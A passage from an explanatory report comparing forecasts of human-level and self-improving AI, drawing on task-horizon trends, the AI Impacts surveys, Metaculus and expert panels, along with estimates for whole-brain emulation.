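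A small change in doubling time makes a large difference over several years. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. That would take about four years at seven months per doubling, but only two years and four months at four months per doubling. Even then, AI would fail half of the year-long tasks, and these would still be tasks whose results somebody can check.

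Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, extrapolate a different measure, AI's success rate on text-based work tasks. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's attempts at more than 6,000 such tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues found that AI was improving gradually at many kinds of work at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas.

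Their forecast for 2030 is further from human-level AI than it sounds, because "success" here means work of minimally sufficient quality on separate tasks. A research project is a long chain of tasks. If twenty tasks must all succeed, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, a success rate of 88% per task gives the whole chain about an 8% chance. At 97%, the chance is about 54%. The difference between the two ends of their range therefore matters much more for self-improving AI than it appears to.

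Both extrapolations also depend on the trend continuing, so they can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Companies may train their models to do well on the tests that forecasters watch.

### Asking people

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which published its fourth round in September 2026. The main question asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this in each round:

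| Year of the answers | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024, before most of the progress that this report describes. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. This could bias the date in either direction, since these researchers know more about the newest systems but also have a stake in them.

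The wording of the question has an even larger effect. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the main date. By comparison, the main date has moved 19 years since 2016. The gap makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task more cheaply than people can also do every job. Sarma and colleagues, discussing an earlier round, suggest that the question about jobs also covers putting the machines to work. But Portfolio's wording concerns when occupations could be automated, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

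On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for human-level AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Users can update their answers at any time, so the median can reflect news sooner than a survey can. Metaculus forecasters also have a good record on short-term questions. However, the site needs a definition that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such a definition is usually narrower, and so easier for AI to meet, than what most people mean by human-level AI. This could explain part of the nine-year gap between the Metaculus forecast and the researchers' forecast.

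The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. It asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the chance of rapid progress, but restored the original wording after criticism from a writer called titotal, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can differ greatly from the chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that progress would be slow would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to wrongly call it rapid.

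In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought human-level AI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. The sample is too small to draw many conclusions about the field, but the answers suggest that many researchers now use these terms loosely. In the same poll, 52% thought human-level AI would need a fundamental discovery.

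None of these questions is about when a singularity will happen. The closest is from a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Forecasters estimated the chance that, over the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction). The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, if AI came to outperform people on month-long research projects. A threefold speed-up would be dramatic, but well short of progress that nobody can predict or control.

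Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies.

### What the current forecasts date

The table lists the main forecasts and the event each date refers to. The dates for human-level AI differ partly because the definitions of it differ, so their average would not correspond to any particular event.

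| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful" AI systems | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Models like Cotra's, with newer trends | AI as important as the Industrial Revolution | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Human-level AI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
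| AI Impacts, same survey | Every occupation could be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Six years of AI progress in two | 8% to 20% in the next few years |
| Schons, 2026 | Human brain emulation, if smaller brains succeed first | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human brain emulation, if it ever arrives | 50% by 2064 |

On these dates, human-level AI would probably come before an emulated human. The order is less clear for a parrot, because the optimistic estimate of 2041 is almost the same as the survey's 2042. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and considers human emulation unlikely before then. But it also expects that spending on the scale of the AI industry's would bring emulation forward considerably.

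### Too early or too slow

The complaint that forecasters are always too early fits Good and Moravec, and fits Markram even better, but so far it does not fit the AI Impacts survey. The survey's forecast date for human-level AI has moved 19 years earlier in eight years, and the expected wait has fallen from 45 years to 18. If researchers always thought that human-level AI was about 20 years away, the date would move a year later every year.

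This supports the opposite complaint, that panels of experts have been too slow. An unbiased group should move its forecast dates later about as often as earlier, since anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. The survey's date has moved earlier three times in a row, and the dates on Metaculus and in models like Cotra's have also moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues think agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence, but the methods are not very independent, because the forecasters follow the same news and read one another's forecasts.

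Revising a forecast does not show that the earlier one was wrong. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say that the dates researchers gave in 2016 were too late, and forecasts could move later again. Shorter-term forecasts are better tests. Greenblatt's prediction for the speed-up at Anthropic looks too low compared with METR's later estimate, but METR's range was wide enough that the upper end of his prediction might still be right.

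The complaints that AI forecasts have been too early and too late are compatible, because they concern different predictions. Forecasters have recently been too slow to expect better performance on measurable tasks, which is a good reason to distrust a late date for, say, automated programming. But the forecasts that came too early were for a machine that could do everything, and nobody has yet shown that doing well on the measured tasks leads quickly to such a machine. Forecasts of the further step to a singularity have no track record.

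Predictions of a working brain model have been too early, as Markram's was, but estimates of the cost of mapping a brain may have been too pessimistic. When the Wellcome Trust's 2023 report on the mouse put the cost of proofreading in the billions, Schons found brain emulation absurd. He now thinks new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Better maps could therefore arrive sooner than forecast and working emulations later, because an emulation needs more than wiring.

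Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process of emulating a brain by much, because it involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry limits how fast some of them can go. If he is right, further progress in AI will bring forward the forecast dates for human-level AI more than those for brain emulation. If he is wrong, the dates for brain emulation could also become much earlier, but only once AI can do much of the research.
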